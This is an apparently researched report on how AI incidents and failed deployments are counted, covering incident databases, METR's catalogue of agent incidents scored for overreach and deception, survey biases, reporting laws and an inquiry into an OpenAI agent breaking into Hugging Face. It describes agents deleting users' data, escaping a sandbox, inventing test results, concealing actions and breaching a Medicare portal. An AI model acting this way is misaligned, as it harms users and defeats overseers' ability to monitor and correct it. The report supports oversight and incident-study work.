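Counts from X probably also miss many cases. Its users are more likely than most people to work in technology, and an engineer whose agent deletes an employer's database may not be free to post about it. Screenshots can be faked, though links to a chat on the provider's own website are much harder to forge. Still, collecting reports from X is fast and picks up cases that newspapers ignore. Only a small fraction of the incidents the researchers collected were also in the AI Incident Database.

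### METR's two scales

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, took a narrower approach. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. By June 2026 there were 44:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | 21 |
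| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared a case anonymously | 2 |

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It rated each incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Within a tier, Claude Opus 4.7 scored overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. The incidents it scored included some by other Claude models and seven of its own.

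Separate scales for overreach and deception are useful because an agent can go far beyond its authority without hiding anything. OpenAI's long-running model, which left its sandbox and posted its results publicly, would probably rank much higher on overreach than on deception. An agent that stays in its assigned folder but invents test results would rank much higher on deception. Recording both only as "misaligned" would lose this difference, which matters because the two agents need different safeguards.

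In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case in the catalogue, as METR concluded. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear there, and METR acknowledges that companies may have failed to notice or report much worse incidents. The count also predates July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

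The 44 incidents don't show how serious misbehaviour usually is. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and picked the most interesting after a quick review. METR collected the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and non-public information. Until a company approved the release of that information, it could leave the project without the public learning of it. Companies could also remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR sometimes omitted an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But the companies could not veto the report, as they could with some of METR's earlier evaluations.

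### Why more entries need not mean more harm

A developer that publishes more incidents will look worse in these collections than one that publishes fewer. Anthropic supplied 21 of the 24 public cases in METR's catalogue and OpenAI supplied three, though OpenAI has disclosed more since. Ranking developers by that count would penalise Anthropic for disclosing incidents in its system cards, and other companies might respond by publishing less.

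Editors' interests affect the counts too. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that Atherton listed for May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and then searched back through the local press. The cluster shows how many cases a search in one small country can uncover, not Kosovo's true share of the world's AI incidents. It suggests that places nobody has searched may have as many cases.

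The same applies to changes over time. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, so the later batch was 47% larger. But the later batch included a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake warning that failed in 2023, and both count towards the database's growth in 2026.

All the collections that rely on the press favour newsworthy incidents. Journalists are more likely to cover a humanoid robot that kicks a boy at a public demonstration than a scoring tool that wrongly puts a few more people each week at the bottom of a waiting list. The people on the list may not even know that the tool exists. Atherton and McGregor warn that prominent companies, rich countries and English-language reports are probably overrepresented, and that a lack of entries for a country or industry is no evidence that it has no incidents. Software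 can reduce the bias towards English, as in the OECD's entry on the X study, where about half of the articles are in Greek, but it can't find incidents that no outlet covered.

Even a complete list of failures would need a denominator to give a failure rate, and Waymo's closed-lane incidents showed how much the rate depends on which denominator is chosen. In July 2016 a security robot made by Knightscope collided with a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre. In a statement that the AI Incident Database quotes as an example of an incident response, the company said its robots had travelled over 25,000 miles and operated for more than 35,000 hours without a reported incident. It also mentioned thousands of encounters with adults and children, which is closer to the figure a parent would need to judge the risk.

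### Estimating the events that no list contains

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many events are missing by comparing two lists. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see what share of the second catch carries a mark. For incidents, the estimate is

*N* = (*a* × *b*) / *m*

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two lists, *m* is the number of events on both, and *N* is the estimated total.

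Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 appear on both. The first list then contains a quarter of the second list's incidents. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, the total is 400. The two lists together have 160 different incidents, so about 240 would be on neither. With lists this short, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 260 to 510 for the total.

The method assumes that being on one list makes an event no more likely to be on the other. Incident databases violate this assumption because they draw on the same news coverage. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened and the press covered 400. One database includes a quarter of the covered incidents (100), and the other independently includes a fifth (80). Both include 20 of the same incidents, so the formula again gives 400, which is the correct number of covered incidents but leaves out the other 600.

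The estimate is also too low when every incident could be listed but famous ones are much more likely to be. Suppose there are 100 famous incidents and 800 obscure ones, and each database independently finds 60% of the famous incidents and 5% of the obscure ones. Each database then has 60 + 40 = 100 entries, and they share 36 famous incidents and 2 obscure ones. The formula gives 100 × 100 / 38, or about 263 incidents, when there were 900.

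Adding a third news-based database would not solve this. A list from a different kind of source, such as X, depends less on the press but risks the opposite error, an estimate that is far too high. If one list mostly covers robotaxis and the other coding agents, they will share few events even if each is nearly complete for its own subject. Researchers would first have to restrict both lists to the same kind of event, such as agents deleting a user's files within a particular six-month period.

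Researchers would also have to recognise when both lists describe the same event. The match for Yue's inbox is easy to miss because one summary names her and reports an attempt to delete emails, while the other describes an unnamed user who lost hundreds of emails. If researchers overlooked 10 of the 20 matches in the first example, their estimate would double from 400 to 800, even though no more incidents had occurred.

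## Company surveys and the bias in reported successes

Incident databases mostly collect failures, while companies' announcements mostly describe successes. A company can use a successful pilot to attract customers and investors, but it gains little by announcing a failed one. Anyone who judges AI by these announcements is prone to survivorship bias, because they mainly read about the pilots that lasted.

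### How 30% can look like 81%

Suppose that a share *s* of pilots succeed, and that companies report each success with probability *a* and each failure with probability *b*. Among the pilots that the public hears about, the share of successes is

reported success share = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 pilots succeed (*s* = 0.3), and companies report half of the successes (*a* = 0.5) and one in 20 of the failures (*b* = 0.05). The public then hears about 150 successes and 35 failures, so 81% of the reported pilots succeeded, compared with 30% of all pilots.

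Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so the result would still be 81% if companies reported every success and a tenth of the failures. Reading more announcements doesn't remove the bias, because 10,000 pilots would produce 1,500 reported successes and 350 reported failures, which is again 81%. A reader who knew the ratio could work out the true success rate, but finding the ratio requires some knowledge of the unreported pilots.

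The formula assumes that each pilot clearly succeeds or fails and that companies describe it accurately. But a company can publish accurate figures about a system and omit the ones that would show its weaknesses.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. A month later it announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* quotes the announcement. OpenAI, which had an interest in the project's success, published the same claims. Both companies said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, that they finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries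 had dropped by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

These figures are weaker evidence about the assistant's behaviour than they seem. The two-thirds of chats credited to the assistant may include some that it passed to a person. Klarna treated the drop in repeat inquiries as a sign of accuracy, but repeat inquiries also fall when customers give up. The software writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant and found it "underwhelming". It recited Klarna's documents and soon handed him to human support, though he praised it for not making things up.

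The satisfaction figure, like Waymo's crash rate, is an average that can hide poor results in the hardest cases. Suppose nine in ten questions are easy, and human staff satisfy 80% of customers whether their questions are easy or hard. An assistant that satisfied 84% of customers with easy questions but only 44% of those with hard ones would have the same overall rate.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said that AI often handled basic tasks such as checking a payment more efficiently than people, but that customers with complex problems tended to be more satisfied with a skilled person. He also admitted that Klarna had not been especially good at automated phone menus and lists of common questions. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, suggests that this made the early results look more impressive, since other companies had already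 dealt with many easy questions by simpler means.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people again. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported that Klarna had taken on only two freelancers under the new scheme at that point. A spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first", though Bloomberg's readers could easily have concluded that the assistant had failed. Siemiatkowski soon said the headlines were wrong and Klarna was giving AI more customer-service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*.

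Klarna's later figures support him, at least on the amount of work. CXM (2025) reported from an earnings call that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million. However, Klarna was also growing quickly, and its results for the fourth quarter of 2025 show a 32% increase in the value of purchases made through the company. More customers bring more questions, so the assistant could have done more work without handling a larger share of the questions.

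Klarna's position in February 2026 was that AI should answer the easy questions and people should provide a "VIP experience". CX Dive reported that Klarna was recruiting some of its own customers to do this work, and that Siemiatkowski said satisfaction with them was "through the roof". According to Fortune (2026), he still expected the total workforce to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 through people leaving rather than layoffs. Also that February, CX Foundation (2026) described the original 2024 announcement as "now-deleted".

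Klarna kept and expanded its assistant while changing how much human help it offered alongside it, so this is not an abandoned deployment. Yet IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026), published on 1 November, used Klarna as an example of a company rehiring after AI had failed to deliver. The assistant was so well known that its supposed failure was as newsworthy as its original success. Neither account included an error rate for hard questions, which an investigator would need to judge whether the assistant was unreliable.

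Siemiatkowski's explanation suggests that Klarna measured the wrong thing. A company that judges customer service mainly by cost can end up with an assistant that keeps people away from staff without solving their problems, as the invented online shop did. But there is no public evidence that Klarna's assistant learned to turn customers away.

### Published trials of clinical AI

Medical researchers have studied selective reporting for longer than business analysts have. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 published trials that compared AI tools with other care. The main result was positive in 70 of them (81%). Nearly two-thirds were single-centre trials, so even an accurate positive result might not carry over to other hospitals.

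The match with the 81% in the invented example is a coincidence, but the same formula applies. If researchers are equally likely to publish positive and negative results, about 81% of all such trials are positive. If they are twice as likely to publish positive ones, the true share is about 69%. If they are ten times as likely, it is about 30%. Readers can't determine from a review of published trials which of these is true, so the 81% is a reason to look for missing trials but doesn't measure how many there are.

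To measure selective publication, researchers need a list of trials that someone made before the results were known. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) had one for antidepressants, because drug companies had registered their trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* compares the FDA's judgement of 74 trials with what appeared in journals:

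| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive. Journals published 37 of the positive trials and 14 of the others, which alone would have raised the positive share to 73%. But 11 of those 14 articles presented their results as positive, so 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94%, appeared positive. Misleading descriptions therefore distorted the record about as much as missing trials did.

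How far this applies to clinical AI is uncertain. The antidepressant companies published their positive trials about 2.5 times as often as the rest. If the same ratio held for AI and no results were described misleadingly, the 81% for AI would correspond to a true rate of about 64%. Academic teams testing an AI tool may have less money at stake than a drug company, but they have less reason to finish writing up a disappointing result if no regulator expects it.

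### What the headline failure rates count

Company surveys should in principle avoid this bias, since respondents can report failures anonymously. Several have produced alarming figures. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT's Project NANDA, became known for reporting that 95% of generative AI pilots bring no measurable return. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. The research firm Gartner predicted in July 2024 that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a proof of concept by the end of 2025, and in June 2025 that they would cancel over 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Ivanova also reports an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return.

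| Figure | Respondents | Definition of failure | Evidence on AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project NANDA, 95% | 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and interviewees from 52 organisations, plus a review of over 300 public projects | No marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit | Opinions on output quality, but no tests |
| S&P Global, 42% | About 1,000 professionals in North America and Europe | The company dropped most of its AI projects before full use | None |
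| Gartner, 30% and 40% | None, because both figures are forecasts | Abandonment after a proof of concept, or cancellation | None |
| IBM, about 75% | 2,000 chief executives | A return below what the project had promised | None |

Project NANDA's 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot, so it is easy to misread as the failure rate for pilots. Of the organisations it studied, 60% had considered AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into use, which is about one in four of those that ran a pilot. General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT did much better, with 50% of organisations piloting them and 40% successfully putting them into use.

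The lack of a financial return is also poor evidence that an AI system misbehaved. An assistant that saves every employee ten minutes a day may work perfectly without any visible effect on the company's accounts. An assistant that wrongly refuses refunds may raise profits, at least until customers leave.

S&P Global's figure comes closer to measuring abandonment, but it counts companies, not projects. A company that dropped two of its three projects counts the same as one that dropped all 20. Most of these projects, like most of those in Chappidi and Singh's survey, ended before full use. S&P Global's respondents named cost, privacy and security as the main obstacles, so the rise from 17% to 42% may have more to do with companies starting too many projects than with any change in how AI behaves. Nearly two-thirds of the chief executives in IBM's survey said that fear of falling behind led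 them to invest in some technologies before they understood the benefits.

Gartner predicts that companies will abandon AI projects, and lists poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear value as likely reasons. Its predictions may be well informed, but a forecast can't confirm that anything has failed. People can nevertheless come to treat forecasts as facts by repeating them. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) cites a Gartner forecast that companies would abandon half of all generative AI projects, alongside survey results from other firms, as evidence of the prevailing view that companies struggle to get beyond pilots.

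### Sinch's survey of withdrawn agents

Sinch, a Stockholm company that sells messaging, voice and email services to businesses, surveyed large companies about AI agents they had deployed to customers. In May 2026 it reported that 74% had rolled back or shut down such an agent because of a governance failure (Sinch, 2026). The rate was 81% among companies that described their guardrails, the controls on what an agent can do and reveal, as fully mature.

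Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes a survey of 2,527 senior people responsible for their organisation's use of AI in customer communications. They worked in ten countries and six industries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. An independent panel recruited them without identifying them as customers of any particular supplier, which makes it less likely that Sinch heard only from its own clients. But nobody checked their answers against company records.

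The 74% applies only to the 62% of sampled organisations that already had an agent in use. Of those roughly 1,570 organisations, about 1,160 had withdrawn an agent, which is 46% of the full sample.

The 74% figure is also a share of organisations, not of agents. Sinch asked whether a deployed agent had "ever" been rolled back or shut down, so a company that had withdrawn one of its ten agents gave the same answer as one that had withdrawn all ten. The more agents a company has, the more likely it is to have withdrawn at least one. If withdrawals are independent, a 28.5% chance of withdrawal per agent would produce the 74% figure at companies with four agents, and a chance of about 13% would produce it at companies with ten. Sinch confuses the two measures in *The real cost of governance failures* (2026), which restates "69% of retail organizations" as 69% of AI agents in retail.

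The survey also does not distinguish a rollback from an abandonment. A company would answer yes whether it returned to last week's version for an afternoon or gave up on AI agents altogether. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at Gartner, told CX Dive that he saw the high rate as almost a positive sign, because companies were finding faults during use and correcting them.

### The stated causes

Respondents who reported a withdrawal chose one of four reasons. Sinch's percentages are shares of all organisations with an agent in use, so the last column converts them into approximate shares of those that had withdrawn one:

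| Answer | Organisations with an agent in use | Those that had withdrawn one |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, exposure of personal data | 31% | 42% |
| Yes, hallucination or brand risk | 22% | 30% |
| Yes, lack of auditability | 16% | 22% |
| Yes, another governance reason | 4% | 5% |
| No | 24% | |
| Don't know | 2% | |

Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) interprets "lack of auditability" as an inability to diagnose what went wrong. It therefore describes 16% of rollbacks as impossible to diagnose fully, although by its own figures the share would be about 22%. If this interpretation is right, roughly one in five organisations that rolled back an agent could not establish the cause, and so could not have written a useful post-mortem.

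But a company might also choose this answer because it found that an agent kept no proper records and switched it off as a precaution, even if nothing had gone wrong in any conversation. The answer therefore covers both agents that failed for unknown reasons and agents that may have worked well, and only the first group is evidence of misbehaviour.

The leading cause, data exposure, is also ambiguous. An agent might reveal a customer's address because someone talked it into doing so, which would be a fault in its behaviour, or because the company's database gave it the wrong customer's file. Sinch classes data exposure as a fault of the infrastructure around an agent and hallucination as a fault of the model or its instructions. By that classification, only the 22% who chose "hallucination or brand risk" clearly had a problem with the model, and even "brand risk" could cover a rude reply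 or a manager's worries before a launch. No answer referred specifically to an agent that exceeded its authority or pursued the wrong goal.

Sinch asked only about governance failures, so its list of reasons also omitted cost, lack of use and changes of strategy. The survey therefore can't show what share of all withdrawals misbehaviour caused, and it doesn't support CX Dive's summary that a "clear majority of rollbacks" were due to governance failures.

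Differences between regions suggest that withdrawal rates depend on more than how the AI behaves. In France, 90% of organisations with an agent in use had withdrawn one, compared with 63% in North America, although companies in both places can buy many of the same models. Sinch attributes the higher figure partly to enforcement by the French privacy regulator, which would make French companies quicker to withdraw an agent for a fault that an American company might tolerate.

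### What Sinch has to sell

Sinch's commercial interest affects how it explains the results more than how it collected them. The cover of its North American summary, also titled *The AI Production Paradox*, has the line "The problem isn’t your AI. It’s your comms infrastructure." Sinch sells communications infrastructure, and the text goes on to discuss how many companies are looking for a new provider.

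The evidence for that diagnosis is weak. Sinch calls satisfaction with infrastructure the best predictor of successful deployment, but the correlation it cites (0.52, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables) is with respondents' confidence in deploying AI. In Sinch's own results, confident organisations were about as likely to have withdrawn an agent (75%) as organisations overall (74%). People who are generally pleased with their company's technology may give high ratings to both its infrastructure and its readiness for AI.

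### Why better detection can raise withdrawals

The 81% rate among companies with mature guardrails could suggest that guardrails don't work. Sinch's product chief, Daniel Morris, instead argues that these companies are "seeing failures sooner" because they monitor their agents better. The arithmetic allows for this. If companies withdraw every misbehaving agent they catch and no others, then

withdrawal rate = misbehaviour rate × share of misbehaving agents caught

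Consider two invented groups of 100 agents each:

| | Well monitored | Poorly monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving agents | 40 | 60 |
| Share caught | 90% | 40% |
| Agents withdrawn | 36 | 24 |
| Misbehaving agents still in use | 4 | 36 |

The well-monitored group has the higher withdrawal rate, 36% against 24%, even though its agents misbehave less often. Its customers are much safer because only four faulty agents remain in use. Someone who chose the group with fewer withdrawals would therefore choose the one whose customers are less safe.

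Companies with better monitoring could withdraw more agents, but there is little evidence that this happened in Sinch's survey. Sinch's *The rollback rate is the wrong metric* cites a LinkedIn poll in which half of the respondents expected to discover a failure only after days or weeks, or when a customer told them. The article then argues that organisations with no rollbacks are "probably experiencing the same failure rate". A poll about how quickly people expect to notice failures can't establish how often their agents fail.

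Companies may also have improved their guardrails because they had to withdraw an agent. Sinch asked about any past withdrawals but only about guardrails as of January 2026. Suppose 74 of 100 companies have withdrawn an agent. Afterwards, 22 of those 74 bring their guardrails to full maturity, as do 5 of the other 26. Of the 27 companies with mature guardrails, 22 (81%) have withdrawn an agent. This example reproduces the survey's result even though monitoring played no part in it.

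The number of agents could matter just as much. In financial services, Sinch found that companies with more mature guardrails had also got further with deployment. If agents at every company have the same 28.5% chance of being withdrawn, a company with four agents has a 74% chance of having withdrawn at least one. With five agents the chance is 81%, so one extra agent would be enough to explain the gap.

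A company may also withdraw more agents because its rules are stricter. Two companies might catch the same wrong answer about delivery times, and the stricter one might shut its agent down while the other corrects a sentence in its instructions. The stricter company would then have a higher withdrawal rate, even though both companies detected faults equally well and their agents behaved the same.

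The answers may also depend on who gave them. Among technical leaders, 77% reported a withdrawal, compared with 69% of business leaders. This eight-point gap is slightly larger than the seven-point gap between companies with mature guardrails and the average. If technical leaders were also more likely to call their guardrails mature, the 81% would partly reflect those leaders' better knowledge of what had happened. Respondents also rated their own guardrails, so some may have called them mature when they were not, and agents at those companies may really have failed more often.

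Several of these explanations could be true at once. To separate them, researchers would need to know how many agents each company had, when each withdrawal happened and when the guardrails came into use. They would also need to put the same test questions to agents at both kinds of company, including agents still in use. If the agents behind mature guardrails gave fewer harmful answers, a higher withdrawal rate would be good for the customers who use those agents.

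## Ways to collect failed pilots and withdrawals systematically

No public list shows how AI pilots end, so researchers have had to rely on press reports and on surveys like Sinch's. Medicine and aviation once had similar gaps in their records. They narrowed them with four methods that could also work for AI:

| Method | What triggers a record | Who sees it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration before the start | A plan to run a trial | Anyone | Unregistered trials, and results that nobody adds |
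| Confidential near-miss reports | Someone notices a danger and decides to report it | A neutral body, which publishes anonymous versions | Dangers that nobody noticed or reported |
| Mandatory incident reports | Harm or danger above a legal threshold | A regulator, and sometimes the public | Failures below the threshold |
| Independent investigation | A serious event | The investigators, then readers of their report | Everything that seems too minor to investigate |

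Only registration would produce a record of every pilot, including the ones that ended quietly.

### Registration before the start

Researchers who register a clinical trial state its purpose, its size and the main outcome it will measure before they know the results. They may still fail to publish a disappointing result, but outsiders can see that the trial took place. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to register them on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov and to post the results within a year of collecting the main data.

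Many sponsors break this law. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and on time or late for 64%. The government could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined any.

Registered plans can also differ from what researchers publish. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, looked at 323 published trials. Researchers had properly registered only 147 of them before the trial ended, and in 31% of those, the published outcomes differed from the registered ones.

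Even so, registration seems to have made researchers report their results more honestly. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US-funded trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Before 2000, when registration became standard for these trials, 17 of 30 (57%) showed a significant benefit. Afterwards only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Researchers who have named their main outcome in advance can't swap it for one that happened to improve. Better standard care may also have contributed to the drop by making new treatments harder to tell apart from old ones.

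The owner of an AI pilot could register the system, its task, the people affected, the planned dates and the result that would count as success. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 pilots succeed, and the public hears about 150 successes and 35 failures. If owners had registered all 1,000, readers would know that 815 were missing. The true success rate could then be anything from 15% to 96.5%, a range too wide to be very useful. Auditors could narrow it by picking 100 of the 815 at random and finding out what happened. They would expect to find about 18 successes, which implies about 297 successes overall, or 30%.

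Deciding which pilots to register would be harder than in medicine, where a trial has a clear beginning. Nobody should have to register an employee's week of trying out a chatbot. A workable rule might cover only systems that influence decisions about people outside the organisation, or that can act on those people's data or money.

### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

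The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1975 with a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened and gives a name and contact details.
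2. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the report and may call back with questions.
3. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, as proof of the report, and remove identifying details from the rest.
4. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards and add a selection of the anonymous reports to a public database.

If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it won't impose a fine or suspension as long as they did so unintentionally, filed within ten days and have a clean record for the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

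NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that people in aviation trust it. No one knows how many accidents it has prevented. NASA also warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

Staff can fail to report most incidents even when they are supposed to. The inspector general of the US health department (2012), in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the events that harmed a sample of patients, partly because they didn't realise that some of these events should be reported.

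A similar reporting system would suit AI trials well, because staff who check the AI's outputs often catch errors before anyone is hurt. Immunity would be harder to arrange. The FAA can offer it to aircraft pilots because it licenses them. Most organisations that trial AI need no licence, and employees who report faults are more afraid of being fired or of breaking a confidentiality agreement with the supplier, so protection would have to come from employment law and from contracts that allow such reports.

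### What the reporting laws cover

Mandatory reporting for AI is new, and the rules differ in who has to report and when:

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A report of a serious incident, usually within 15 days | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | A report of a critical safety incident within 15 days | January 2026 |
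| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million | A report of a critical safety incident within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of such models | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

The dates and deadlines for the American laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), except those for the Illinois audits, which come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

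The European rule has the widest reach, since high-risk systems include many used in hiring, welfare and policing. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets shorter deadlines of 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate and correct the fault after reporting the incident, and must not alter the system beforehand in any way that could affect a later search for the causes. This rule is valuable because evidence about a faulty system often disappears when its owner repairs or removes it.

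The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance and a reporting template. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers would send updates every four weeks until they resolved the incident, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep their documents for at least five years. The EU's AI Office will receive some reports directly, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help the office spot a fault that appears in several countries.

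Article 73 has applied since August 2026 but may have little effect yet. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It is unclear whether a provider has to report on a "high-risk" system before those rules apply.

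None of these laws would reliably capture a pilot that ended without serious harm. The American ones apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, not to the cities, shops and landlords that try them out. None of the laws would have required New York City to report its business chatbot.

There are narrow exceptions. In Europe, an infringement of fundamental rights counts as a serious incident even if nobody is injured, so a welfare pilot like Amsterdam's might qualify if it had probably discriminated against applicants. But Amsterdam stopped because it could not rule discrimination out, which takes less evidence than showing that discrimination was probable. Three of the four parts of California's definition require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe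 materially more likely. OpenAI's long-running model disclosed one of its workarounds, so it would probably not have met that definition. In Illinois, an auditor checking a developer's safety practices might come across a paused model, but only if the audit covers models in internal use.

### Two months before Australia knew

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was at least 63 days, counting from 30 June to 1 September, which is at least four times California's limit and 21 times New York's.

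Those limits start when a company discovers or identifies an incident, so the 63 days don't establish how long OpenAI knew. The American laws also wouldn't have required a report to Australia, and the incident may have been too minor to report at all. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident itself "completely unacceptable". A reporting threshold based on harm would reflect only the first judgement. The operator of a government health portal has good reason to want to know that an AI agent got in, whatever it did there, because another agent might use the same weakness.

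Records can also be deleted before anyone collects them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. If a company finds out after 63 days that an agent entered its systems, an operator with a 30-day limit may already have deleted the records.

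### Independent investigation

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its models to the break-in at Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. METR wants AI companies to track incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were in place, whether the models deceived anyone, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, examining whether particular training runs rewarded this behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause or only the symptom.

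To answer such questions, investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train again and check whether the behaviour disappears. Such a test could have confirmed OpenAI's explanation of why its ChatGPT update flattered users.

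The next day METR agreed with OpenAI on seven questions for an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. Two METR researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and took no payment. OpenAI could redact their report, but they stated that it had cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report said so. The inquiry fell well short of METR's own proposal:

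| What METR had proposed | What the inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| A search for the causes in training | Earlier incidents from training were out of scope |
| An assessment of the developer's planned fixes | OpenAI's plans were out of scope |

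The inquiry focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs in May. It also left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to the investigators' summary (reposted by beSpacific, 2026).

The three researchers had little time to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. If each had worked ten hours a day and read only the messages and files, they would have had about nine seconds for each one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that they instead relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the incident. Cotra said they didn't believe this agent had deceived them but could not confirm it. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The researchers had to correct one AI summary that failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious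 and deceptive.

Critics objected that an inquiry on these terms should not be called independent. OpenAI set the scope, could remove text, supplied the computing power and can decide whether to invite the same people back. The redactions seem the least serious of these problems, since the investigators vouched for what remained. The limited scope matters more, because even honest researchers can't find the cause of a model's behaviour if they aren't allowed to examine its training or run it.

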